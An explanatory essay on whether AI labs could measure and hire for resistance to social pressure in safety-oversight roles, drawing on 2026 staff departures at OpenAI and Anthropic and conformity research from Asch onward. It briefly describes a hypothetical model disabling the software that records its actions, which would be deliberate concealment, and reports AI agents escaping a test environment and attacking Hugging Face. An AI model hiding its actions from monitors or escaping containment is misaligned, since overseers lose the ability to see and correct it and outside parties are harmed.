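# Can resistance to social pressure be measured and selected for in AI safety roles?

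## What is resistance to social pressure, and why would an AI safety job need it?

Resistance to social pressure is the ability to reach a judgement based on the evidence, and to state it, when colleagues, friends or superiors want a different one. Psychologists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly by observing who gives way to a group or an authority. It matters at companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because they employ some of their staff to say when a model is too dangerous to train further or release. These companies could hire for this ability if people have lasting differences in it and employers can detect them.

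An AI safety evaluator might spend the weeks before a launch testing whether a new model can break into computer networks. Four days before the launch, she finds that in 3 of 40 test runs the model switched off the software that was recording its actions. She thinks this was deliberate concealment. Six colleagues look at the same records and blame a fault in the test set-up. Customers are waiting, and a rival has just released its own model. Nobody threatens her, but she has to decide what to write in her report.

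### The jobs and the pressures on them

An oversight role is a job whose holder must judge, and may have to oppose, an AI lab's decisions on safety grounds. Some people in these roles test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, or tendencies, such as deceiving their testers. Mikita Balesni did this kind of work at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Others write the safety reports that accompany a new model. David Robinson led those reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Others advise on whether a release should go ahead, and may sit on a body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's safety case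 programme.

Few of these people decide anything alone. An evaluator's finding goes into a report, a committee reads it, and executives hear the committee's advice. At each step, people can soften a doubt without lying.

Lack of time is one source of pressure. Robinson wrote after leaving that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Money is another source, because labs pay staff partly in shares. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was seeking a stock market listing at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own at more than $1 trillion. Anthropic has since listed. An evaluator who delays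 a launch may be costing her colleagues and herself money.

Shared belief in the mission may be harder to resist than either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that staff there understand the dangers well but think no rival would act as responsibly, so getting there first seems safest. On that view, delay carries its own safety risk, so a colleague who wants to launch can sincerely argue for it on the same safety grounds an evaluator would use.

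Social pressure can also work against release. Top researchers are scarce and very highly paid, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes them openly challenging executives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised in public. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on "pacing" AI development. In a team where most people have signed, it may be awkward to say that a model is safe. Someone fit for an oversight role has to be able to report an unwelcome result, whether it suggests that a model is dangerous or harmless.

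### Ways of yielding and ways of resisting

*Conformity* means changing one's answer or conduct to match a group's. The evaluator conforms if she deletes or softens her finding because six colleagues read the records differently. She might do this to avoid disapproval or conflict, which is called *normative influence*. In that case she still thinks the model hid its actions, but she does not want to be the person who stopped the launch. Or she might take her colleagues' view as evidence, which is called *informational influence*. They know the test software better than she does, and perhaps it does fail in that way.

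Yielding to informational influence is often sensible, and the right amount can be calculated. Suppose the evaluator starts out 70% sure that the concealment was real, and each of her six colleagues judges such cases correctly 70% of the time, whether or not the concealment was real. All six tell her it was a software fault, and she can't see whether they reached that view separately. If they each examined the records independently, her confidence should fall below 2%. If five of them merely repeated what the first one said, the six opinions count as one and her confidence should fall only to 50%, which is ample reason to hold the launch and run the test again.

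*Obedience* is doing what a person in authority orders, and it doesn't require a group. The evaluator obeys if the release manager tells her to move the finding to an appendix and she does.

*Independence* means judging by the evidence, whether that leads to agreement or disagreement with the group. The evaluator might repair the test software, repeat the 40 runs, find that the effect has gone, and tell her colleagues they were right. She would still be acting independently, but a lab that counted only her objections would miss it. *Anticonformity* means opposing the group regardless of the evidence. An anticonformist evaluator would call the model dangerous if everybody wanted to launch it and harmless if everybody were alarmed. Observers can't tell from a single meeting whether someone who disagrees is independent or anticonformist.

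All of this concerns how a person arrives at a view. *Dissent* is openly stating disagreement with a group or superior. A person can think independently without dissenting. The evaluator may stay convinced that the model hid its actions but say nothing at the launch meeting, in which case the lab doesn't benefit from her judgement.

*Moral courage* is narrower than dissent. It means acting to stop or correct another person's wrongdoing despite a risk to oneself. An honest dispute over three odd test runs involves no wrongdoing. But if the manager removes the finding from a report the public will rely on, that is wrongdoing, and the evaluator needs moral courage to confront the manager when she might lose her job. If she reports it to a regulator, she is *whistleblowing*, which means that an insider discloses an organisation's wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Some studies would also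 count reporting it to the lab's own board as whistleblowing and others would not, so their figures are not always comparable.

People in oversight roles spend most of their working time on honest disputes about unclear results, so evidence about people who exposed fraud is only partly relevant.

### What it would mean to measure this

Suppose the evaluator does speak up, and the lab wants more people like her. It has to assume that she did so because of a *trait*, a lasting tendency to think, feel or behave in a certain way. But she may have spoken up only because her manager was away that day, or because another lab had just offered her a job.

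To separate the person from the occasion, researchers observe many people and calculate a *correlation* (*r*), which is the strength of the linear relation between two measures on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means none. Correlations are easy to overrate. If a test correlates at 0.3 with speaking up, and both measures follow the usual bell curve, about 60% of the people who score above average on the test will also speak up more than average, compared with 50% for a test unrelated to speaking up. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 67%.

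*Test-retest reliability* is how closely people's scores on a test agree when they take it again later. A questionnaire that ranks the same applicants differently in March and June measures little that lasts. But even a highly reliable measure can be useless for choosing evaluators, as shoe size in adults would be.

An employer wants a test with *predictive validity*, the correlation between a test score and the later behaviour it is meant to predict. A lab could measure this by testing people when it hires them and then recording, over some years, who reports unwelcome findings and who withholds them. This is difficult because an evaluator may meet only a handful of such findings in a career, and how she handles one is a poor measure of how she generally behaves. That noise lowers the correlation even if the trait is real.

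### Resignations, dismissals and complaints in 2026

Several people at the labs spoke out in the autumn of 2026, but their jobs and circumstances differed a good deal, so studying them may not show whom to hire.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a series of posts on X saying that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train models and did not hold an oversight role. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He objected to the race between companies and expected it to lead them to cut corners. Neither Mills nor Nolan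 mentions any earlier complaint to managers, so it is unclear whether he first raised his concerns internally. By the definitions above, he dissented at a real cost, but the headline's term "whistleblower" fits loosely because he disclosed no particular act of wrongdoing.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The AP's report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), cites the company's earlier promise to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026).

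Robinson's case is closer to the job in question. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and announced that he was leaving, after three and a half years at the company, in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He called OpenAI's culture "broken" and said that labs should run like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning. "Perhaps I should have stayed and fought", he wrote, before explaining that the pace of work had left little room to press for this from within. He thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come largely from outside the company. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening security and expanding its work with outside evaluators.

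OpenAI could point to a recent example. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, noted that in the same week the company had shelved the launch of an Astra series model after it failed OpenAI's own safety tests.

The dismissals are the hardest of these events to interpret. On 1 October OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). They were Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, who studied whether humans can still follow a model's written reasoning. According to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported an allegation that they had shared confidential material with an outside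 AI safety organisation. Dealing with such organisations had been part of the work. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in the investigation of a July incident. In that incident, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In their letter of 8 October the three denied misconduct and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They wrote that staff had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do so. OpenAI answered that there had been a "significant breach of trust" and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The public record does not settle the dispute, but it does show that OpenAI had tolerated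 a good deal of open criticism until then. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. But an employee deciding whether to speak acts on what she thinks happened to the last person, and the company's reasons may not reach her or convince her.

By late November the unease had spread, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources said that many employees no longer believed the labs' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Researchers and other employees said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping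 a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". These accounts show that such worries exist at both companies, but not what share of the staff holds them or how many employees raised them with a manager.

### Why these cases cannot say whom to hire

Suppose a psychologist tested Coxon, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers and found all five unusually stubborn. To learn whether stubbornness had anything to do with speaking up, somebody would also have to test the people who kept quiet. If nine in ten AI researchers are just as stubborn, the trait doesn't explain why these five spoke up and others didn't. People who had the same doubts but kept quiet do not appear in the news, and neither do those who objected in a meeting, won the argument and went back to work. For example, the reports on the cancelled Astra launch do not name the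 person who first argued for stopping it.

Staying at a lab also doesn't show that a person is a conformist. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's posts that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, publicly confirmed much of what Coxon had said. Both were still employees when they wrote. They shared much of Coxon's view of the danger but reached a different conclusion about where to work, and they may have reached it independently. An evaluator who examines a model carefully and sincerely thinks it is fit to release may also be judging independently.

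Circumstances also affect whether people speak out, so someone who looks brave may only have been in a safer position. Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, and a researcher whom rival labs would readily hire risks less by speaking than a junior colleague whose visa depends on the job. Outside assessors and legal protection can reduce the risk further.

Resigning is also a strange measure of fitness for an oversight role, since someone who resigns can no longer object to the next launch. An AI lab would need to predict who will find a problem, report it to people who do not want to hear it, and stay in the job. Studying this behavior properly requires observing everyone who faces the same pressure, including those who give in, and knowing what the right answer was. A laboratory experiment can meet both conditions.

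## Do people differ reliably in how far they yield to a group?

People differ widely in how far they yield to a group, and one five-minute test ranks them in a fairly similar order when they retake it nine months later. It is much less certain that people who resist in one kind of situation also resist in another, which a lab would be assuming if it hired on such a test.

### Asch's line experiment

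In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) put 123 male college students, one at a time, in a classroom with a group, usually of seven to nine others, who had secretly agreed to give the same wrong answers. Each student thought he was being tested on how well he judged lengths. The experimenter put up one card with a single line and another with three lines of clearly different lengths, one of which matched the single line. Everyone took turns calling out the number of the matching line. The student sat second to last, so he heard nearly everybody else's answer before he gave his own.

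In the first two rounds everybody gave the right answer. In the third, the single line was 3 inches long and the others all matched it with a line of 3¾ inches. In all, they gave unanimous wrong answers in 12 of the 18 rounds. Asch had told them to answer firmly, but not to argue with the student or act surprised at what he said. The experimenter wrote down every answer without comment. The session took about 20 minutes.

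Asch also had 37 other students judge the same lines alone and write their answers down. Thirty-five of them made no mistakes. So when a student in a group chose the wrong line, the group was almost certainly the reason.

On average, the students in groups gave a wrong answer in 4.4 of the 12 rounds, or 37% of the time. But this average describes few of them, since only 13 of the 123 erred four or five times. The individual results were spread across the whole range:

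| Wrong answers out of 12 | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 24% |
| 1 to 3 | 35 | 28% |
| 4 to 7 | 24 | 20% |
| 8 to 11 | 29 | 24% |
| 12 | 6 | 5% |

Psychologists usually call this a conformity experiment, although the most common score was zero and nearly two thirds of the answers were correct. *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased* (Jarrett, 2015) suggests that it arguably showed the power of independence. The table fits both readings, since about a quarter of the students never gave way and about three quarters gave at least one answer they could plainly see was wrong.

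Some students gave way only partly. In certain rounds, the group chose the worst of the three lines, and the other wrong line was between that one and the correct one in length. Students chose this middle line in 49 of their 178 errors in those rounds. In other rounds, the group's choice and the less extreme wrong line were on opposite sides of the correct length, and students picked the less extreme line in only one of 81 errors. They seem to have been compromising between what they saw and what they heard. An evaluator does something similar if she changes "the model hid its actions" to "some actions were not recorded". A lab would miss this kind of partial yielding if it counted only outright reversals.

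### Why one session does not prove a trait

Asch's students were consistent within the session. He showed the same set of lines twice without a break, so he could compare each person's first six chances to yield with the last six. Of the 123 students, 101 made either two or fewer errors in both halves or three or more in both. Students who made no errors in the first half averaged 0.33 in the second, and those who made six averaged 5.7.

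Asch left open whether this consistency reflected a trait. It might come from a lasting ability to trust one's own experience against other people's, or it might come from commitment. A student who had twice called out the wrong number in front of a group would look foolish switching to the right one, and a student who had twice contradicted the group would have a position to defend. In that case, the first few answers could depend on something accidental, such as whether he took the first disagreement for a joke, and the rest would follow from those. Of the 94 students who ever yielded, 79 had done so by the group's fourth wrong answer, which fits either explanation.

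Asch wrote that deciding between them would require watching the same people in several situations that each forced a choice between independence and submission. That was outside the scope of his study. *The power of social influence*, a later replication from Bern, also scored each person by counting wrong answers, this time over six rounds.

Research on a different ability shows that results from a single session can be misleading. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures of how well people can tell whether their own judgements are right. On every measure, people's scores in one half of the data agreed very closely with those in the other half, but on most measures their scores agreed poorly with those from when they took the tests again later.

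Asch's experiment is hard to repeat on the same person because it depends on a deception that he explained to each student afterwards. Testing for lasting differences between people requires a task they can do twice.

### The Berlin Estimate AdjuStment Task

Molleman, Kurvers and van den Bos designed such a task and described it in *Unleashing the BEAST* (2019). The Berlin Estimate AdjuStment Task, or BEAST, takes about five minutes. A person looks at a picture of a crowd of animals for six seconds and estimates how many there are. She then sees the estimate of somebody who looked at the same picture earlier, and makes a second estimate. Her score for the round is the fraction of the distance she moved towards the other person:

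*s* = (second estimate − first estimate) / (other person's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses that there are 50 animals, sees that another person guessed 70, and settles on 58. Her estimate moved by 8 and the first guesses were 20 apart, so *s* = 8/20 = 0.4. An *s* of 0 means that she ignored the other estimate, and 1 means that she adopted it. Her score for the task is her average *s* over several rounds, typically five.

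The task ranks people fairly consistently over time. *Brain structure correlates of social information use* (de Groot, Hofmans and van den Bos, 2024) reports that the task's designers retested people after nine months and found a correlation of 0.60 between the two sets of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 70% of people who score above average on the first test will do so on the second. This is a good result for a five-minute task. Commitment to an early answer is very unlikely to explain it, because few people would remember after nine months how far they had moved.

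*Unleashing the BEAST* found that the scores were also related to behaviour in other tasks where people learn from one another, and to how conformist people said they were. The links with questionnaires may be fragile, though. *Validating the dual evolutionary foundations of political values in a US sample* found no reliable relation between BEAST scores and questionnaires about authority and social control, although earlier work had found one with right-wing authoritarianism. Those questionnaires measure political values, so the result does not directly contradict the link with self-reported conformity.

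People who yield more than others also tend to do so when the social information changes. In *Strategies for integrating disparate social information*, Molleman, Tump and colleagues (2020) showed 95 American adults the estimates of three people instead of one. When the three agreed closely with each other, participants moved 42% of the way towards the average of the three estimates. When one of the three was close to the participant's own view and the other two were far from it, they moved only 28%. A single ally similarly reduced conformity in Asch's later experiments. But the people who moved most in one condition also tended to move most in the others, with correlations of at least 0.76. A few participants almost always kept their first estimate, and others almost always compromised. Participants completed all the conditions in one sitting, so this is weaker evidence of a trait than the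 nine-month retest.

However, an employer could not simply hire the lowest scorers. Of the 159 students whose data de Groot and colleagues had kept up to that point, 18 never changed their answers. The researchers judged those 18 unreliable and left them out of their main analysis. They may have been the most resistant people in the sample, or they may have clicked through as fast as possible to get paid, since either would produce a score of zero.

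Moving towards the other person's estimate is usually right in this task. If the other person is as good at counting animals as the participant, both guesses deserve equal weight, and the best score is about 0.5. The students averaged 0.21. In the version that de Groot and colleagues used, the other estimate also nearly always lay in the direction of the true number, so moving towards it generally improved the answer. Someone who scores zero is therefore ignoring useful evidence, and the score shouldn't be read as a sign of independence.

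The task can't identify anticonformists either. Someone who guesses 50, sees 70 and changes her answer to 42 has a score of −0.4, and de Groot and colleagues excluded rounds with scores below 0 or above 1. *The Wisdom of the Network* (2018) uses a similar formula and defines resistance to social influence as 1 minus the size of the movement in either direction. She would then get a resistance score of 0.6, the same as if she had moved to 58.

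### Tasks that move everyone and rank people badly

Other behavioural measures have been less reliable than BEAST when people took them twice. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) had 39 people decide how far to follow advice as conditions changed, then repeat the task two weeks later. Most of the measures had a reliability below 0.5, which the researchers classed as poor. Measurement noise explained part of the inconsistency and practice explained a smaller part. Much of the change within people remained unexplained, and the researchers thought it might reflect passing states, such as mood or tiredness. These figures are rough, because a true reliability of 0.5 could easily appear as 0.25 or 0.7 in a sample of only 39 people.

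Questionnaire scores are usually more stable over time than behavior in tasks. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered the same questions and played the same five economic games twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.88 for their scores on the Big Five, a standard set of five broad personality traits, but only 0.44 for their choices in the games. Some of the gap comes from the number of observations. People gave the same answer to an individual question 58% of the time and made the same choice in an individual game 53% of the time, but the personality scores combined answers to 44 questions, while there were only five games to combine.

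A lab could therefore make a behavioural test more reliable by giving it more than once and averaging the scores. If chance errors on different days are unrelated, averaging two sittings raises a reliability of 0.60 to 0.75, and averaging three raises it to about 0.82.

More observations help less when people barely differ in the first place. Reliability can be written as a fraction:

reliability = variance of lasting differences / (variance of lasting differences + variance of noise)

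Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. Suppose chance variation in a person's score on a conformity test has a standard deviation of 1 point. If people's lasting levels of conformity have a standard deviation of 2 points, the test's reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If their lasting levels have a standard deviation of only half a point, the reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, and people's ranking depends mostly on chance.

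An experimenter who wants to demonstrate a social effect will prefer a test in which nearly everyone reacts in the same way, because the effect is then easy to detect in a small sample. For example, if every student yielded to the group in 11 or 12 rounds out of 12, the experiment would clearly show the group's influence but would be almost useless for telling the students apart. The tasks that work best as experiments are often poor at ranking individuals, a problem psychologists call the *reliability paradox*.

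Pennington, Birch-Hurst and colleagues (2025), in *Are we capturing individual differences?*, describe the paradox in social cognition, the study of how people read and respond to others. One popular task measures automatic imitation. People lift a finger more quickly if they see a hand on the screen lifting the same finger. This effect is strong and robust across many studies, and researchers have used individual scores on it to predict autism and narcissism. Yet when Pennington and colleagues looked for earlier studies that had retested people to check whether this task and four others in common use ranked them consistently, they found none. They therefore tested 150 people twice, two to three weeks apart.

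Asch's experiment largely escapes the paradox, because his students ranged from complete independence to complete yielding. Its weakness is the missing retest.

### How noise shrinks correlations

As Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022), in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, point out, a measure's reliability puts an upper limit on its correlation with anything else. The standard formula for this is:

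observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome)

Suppose the tendency to resist a group has a true correlation of 0.5 with the tendency to report unwelcome findings at work. If the lab's test of resistance and its record of who reported what each have a reliability of 0.6, the lab will observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.3. Even if the two tendencies were perfectly correlated, it would observe only 0.6.

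Noise in the lab's records makes the test look worse than it is, but doesn't change whom the lab hires or how they behave. Noise in the test leads the lab to hire some of the wrong people. In this example, the test's correlation with how evaluators generally behave is 0.5 × √0.6, or about 0.39, but its correlation with the lab's records is only 0.3.

Those records would probably be noisier than the example assumes, because unwelcome findings are rare. If the outcome's reliability were 0.2, the observed correlation would fall to about 0.17. The lab might then abandon a useful test because it seemed not to work.

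The formula can also make a correlation look stronger than it is. A researcher who observes a correlation of 0.12 and assumes that both measures have a reliability of 0.3 will estimate the true correlation at 0.4. If the measures are more reliable than that, the estimate is too high, so the correction needs measured reliabilities rather than assumed ones.

### Do the same people yield in different situations?

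Asch's question about different situations is still the important one for hiring. An evaluator who trusts her own count of animals may yield when her whole team dislikes her report.

*Informational and Normative Influence on Conformity in Autism* reports a small study in which autistic and non-autistic people rated their preferences in one task and counted dots in another. Counting dots allows informational influence because it has a right answer, while a shift towards other people's preferences, which have no right answer, may be normative. People who conformed more in one task did not clearly conform more in the other. The correlation was 0.12 among non-autistic people and 0.26 among autistic people, neither statistically significant.

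This result is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the two tendencies are unrelated. Judging from the reported p-values, each group had only about 30 people, so the true correlation among non-autistic people could be anything from slightly negative to nearly 0.5. Both scores must also contain noise. If each task had a reliability of 0.6, correcting for this noise would raise the two correlations to 0.20 and about 0.43.

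Preference tasks have the added problem that regression to the mean can look like conformity. Someone who gives a face an unusually high rating will tend to rate it lower the next time, whatever anybody else thinks, because part of the first rating was chance. The group's rating will usually have been lower than her first one too, so she seems to have moved toward the group. A study that doesn't correct for this will score people as conforming even when nobody influenced them.

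BEAST scores carry over to other tasks where people learn from each other's answers, but all of those tasks involve using information. Together, the results support a lasting tendency to use or ignore other people's estimates, but give little support for a general ability to withstand social pressure.

### Strangers, small sums and pictures of animals

BEAST mostly measures informational influence, because the other person took part earlier, will never meet the participant and cannot disapprove of her second estimate. *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, which used BEAST with young people, describes it as a setting in which social values and preferences are irrelevant. American online workers in the original study earned $1.00 plus a bonus, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Welcome to the demo of the BEAST*. The students de Groot and colleagues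 tested could earn a bonus of up to €1.

An evaluator who disagrees with six colleagues also faces informational influence, so a test of how she weighs other people's judgements is relevant to part of her job. But it would not measure what she does when she is sure of her finding and afraid of their reaction.

Experiments in groups come closer to this. In *Playing nice*, Deuker, Müller and colleagues (2013) asked groups of five to memorise faces and then say which ones they had seen before. In the first part, participants sat around a table, held up their answers, looked at everyone else's and wrote down a final decision. In the second, they sat apart and saw invented answers beside photographs of the other four. Brain scans of some participants showed more activity in an area linked to conflict when the majority was wrong than when it was right. *Playing nice* takes this to suggest that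 people conformed mainly for normative reasons. The inference is indirect, because even someone who doesn't mind the others' disapproval can experience conflict on noticing that four people remember something different.

Deutsch and Gerard raised a more basic objection in the 1950s in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They argued that people in the major experiments of the time, including Asch's, had made their judgements as individuals who happened to be in the same room, not as members of a group.

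At one small private college in Asch's experiments, the people giving wrong answers were often acquaintances of the student being tested, and sometimes friends, whom he would have to face again. These students' education had also stressed self-reliance and standing up for one's convictions. They seemed to Asch to be in the strongest conflict, but they gave wrong answers 33% of the time, compared with 43% and 39% at the other two colleges. The differences were not statistically significant. Their education may have helped them resist while their friendships made it harder, but Asch could not tell because he had not varied the two separately. None of these students risked a job or a shareholding by naming the right line.

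## Do personality tests pick out the people who resist in experiments?

Personality tests identify the people who resist in experiments only a little better than chance. When researchers have compared test scores with how far people yielded in an experiment, most traits made no detectable difference, and the traits that did often varied from study to study. Agreeable and conscientious people yielded more in several experiments, which is a problem for employers, who usually want both qualities.

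A personality questionnaire is useful to an AI lab only if the people it scores as independent give in to pressure less often than everyone else. If they do, it would suit the lab much better than an experiment, because applicants can complete it in ten minutes, nobody has to deceive them, and scores are usually steadier over time than behaviour in tasks.

### Crutchfield's three-day assessment

In *Conformity and character*, Crutchfield (1955) compared personality with yielding to a group, using the kind of assessment done at the Institute of Personality Assessment and Research. In 1953, a hundred men had spent three days there while its staff studied the qualities that make people good at their profession. Crutchfield's participants, like Asch's, faced a majority that contradicted them, but they answered anonymously.

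*The power of social influence*, the Bern replication by the sociologists Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader, lists the traits associated with independence in Crutchfield's results. They include intellectual competence, ego strength (roughly, staying in control of oneself under strain), leadership ability, self-respect and tolerance of ambiguity. People who yielded tended to be anxious, authoritarian, distrustful and conventional.

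These results came from only 50 people. In a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.53. Crutchfield measured intellectual competence by staff ratings rather than a test. An assessor who comes to admire someone over three days may rate him highly for competence, leadership and self-respect alike, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. If many of the ratings arose this way, the long list of traits may mostly reflect one general good impression.

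Later work on ability and self-esteem was inconsistent. In one study of schoolchildren, marks were unrelated to conformity, while in another, high achievers conformed less. Japanese researchers also disagreed about whether people with low self-esteem yield more.

### The Bern replication

Franzen and Mader tested such claims with better measures and a larger sample. In spring 2021 they recruited 210 people on the Bern campus, with an average age of about 23. Each sat in a row with five student assistants posing as participants, and answered fifth out of six. The assistants named the wrong line in six of the ten rounds. Everybody received 20 Swiss francs for taking part, and a randomly chosen half also earned one franc for each correct answer.

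The researchers excluded eight people, including three who had recognised the experiment or suspected the others, which left 202. When the group was wrong, participants gave the same wrong answer in 33% of rounds without the bonus, close to Asch's 37%, and in 25% with it. The bonus therefore reduced yielding but did not end it, although one franc is a small reward for contradicting five people. Almost nobody disagreed with the assistants when they named the right line, so the people who resisted the wrong answers were evidently not opposing the group for its own sake, at least when judging lines.

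The same participants then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics after hearing the assistants' answers. When the assistants said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, compared with 29% when the assistants said the opposite. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. These results show that groups can sway stated opinions as well as judgements of length, but they don't identify which individuals were swayed, because someone who agreed with the assistants may already have held that view.

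For that reason the personality analysis used only the lines, where each person's score was the number of wrong answers out of six. Participants had completed questionnaires on self-esteem and the need for approval, a short intelligence test made up of six visual puzzles, and a test of the Big Five. The Big Five traits are:

- openness, or interest in new ideas and experiences
- conscientiousness, or self-discipline and a sense of duty
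- extraversion, or sociability and energy
- agreeableness, or warmth and a wish to avoid conflict
- neuroticism, or a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions.

More open people gave fewer wrong answers, and openness was the only one of these measures with a statistically significant relation to yielding in the whole sample. Among women, those with a greater need for approval yielded slightly more. Intelligence, self-esteem and the other four traits had no reliable relation to yielding.

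The null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the personality test had only ten questions, two for each trait. Suppose people's answers to the two agreeableness questions correlate at 0.3. The sum of those answers then has a reliability of 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3), or about 0.46. If the count of wrong answers has a reliability of 0.7 and the true correlation between agreeableness and yielding is 0.25, the expected observed correlation is 0.25 × √(0.46 × 0.7), or about 0.14. That is roughly the smallest correlation that counts as significant among 202 people, so the study would have about an even chance of missing it.

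The effect found for openness might be due to chance, though noise of this kind can't explain it. Someone who tests eight unrelated characteristics at the usual 5% threshold has about a one in three chance of getting at least one false positive. It counts in the finding's favour that Franzen and Mader had predicted it, reasoning that open people think for themselves and rely less on what others do. They still called it puzzling and wrote that others must replicate it before it counts as reliable.

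### Cartoons, quizzes and false memories

A study using a longer personality test found a different result. In *Assessing relationships between conformity and meta-traits in an Asch-like paradigm*, Kosloff, Irish and colleagues (2017) asked students to rate how funny some unfunny cartoons were. 103 students rated them alone, and 102 rated them among confederates who had been told to give high ratings. The confederates raised the students' ratings a great deal, especially among those who scored high on *Stability*, a combination of agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism. According to Franzen and Mader, all 102 students in the group condition were women, and each of the three traits was associated with more conformity. Openness on its own was not associated with conformity.

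These students may have agreed more out of politeness than conviction. Calling a dull cartoon funny pleases the group and has no downside, and no measurement can prove the rating wrong. Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, note that Stability predicted conformity when participants were face to face with the group. In private ratings, people high in *Plasticity*, which combines extraversion and openness, conformed more. This is hard to reconcile with the Bern result, where open people yielded less.

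In *Impact of contextual and personal determinants on online social conformity*, Wijenayake, van Berkel and colleagues tested people online, without an audience. They gave 50 participants a quiz with 34 questions, some factual and some about opinions. After each answer, participants saw an invented bar chart of what others had chosen and could change their answer. As in the cartoon study, conscientious people switched to the majority's answer more often. So did people high in neuroticism, although such people had yielded less to the confederates. Perhaps people prone to worry doubt their own answers more, which would make them switch more in this quiz because participants switched mostly when they were unsure. With 50 participants, the contradiction could also be due to chance.

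In *Conformity in virtual environments* (Coppolino Perfumi, Cardelli and colleagues, 2016), 181 Italian students answered questions on a computer after seeing the supposed answers of five others. The students' Big Five scores, anxiety, self-esteem and confidence in their own abilities did not predict who conformed. This was almost inevitable on a version of Asch's line-comparison task, where only 1.4% of answers followed the wrong majority. But the students conformed 30% of the time on the most ambiguous task, matching adjectives with invented words, so the lack of a relation there is better evidence against a strong effect of personality.

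Openness does reappear in eyewitness research. In *Personality and Memory Conformity*, participants watched a film and discussed it with another witness, who mentioned six true details and six false ones. People low in openness, extraversion and neuroticism later reported more of the false details as their own memories. They may have sincerely believed those details, so the result is closer to informational influence than to yielding to pressure.

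A person's view of the particular issue may predict resistance better than a general trait does. Capuano and Chekroun describe an experiment in which 170 students discussed torture in an online chat where the majority disagreed with them. Students who saw their position as a moral conviction resisted more, both in public and when they gave their opinion privately afterwards. An evaluator may similarly resist pressure over a model that could help someone make a weapon but give in over one that flatters its users.

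### Obedience on a game show

The clearest link between personality and yielding comes from research on obedience. In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Many continued to the end. Milgram was certain that personality had something to do with who obeyed, but wrote that he had not found out what.

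Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, followed up adults from the Paris area who had taken part in what they believed was the pilot of a television game show. Each participant asked 27 questions of an unseen contestant who was working with the researchers. For every wrong answer, the participant had to pull a lever that supposedly gave the contestant a shock, which rose by 20 volts each time, up to 460. The participant heard recorded grunts from 80 volts, then screams and pleas to stop, and silence after 420 volts. If a participant hesitated, the host, a well-known weather presenter, urged them up to five times to go on. In the standard version, 81% continued to 460 volts.

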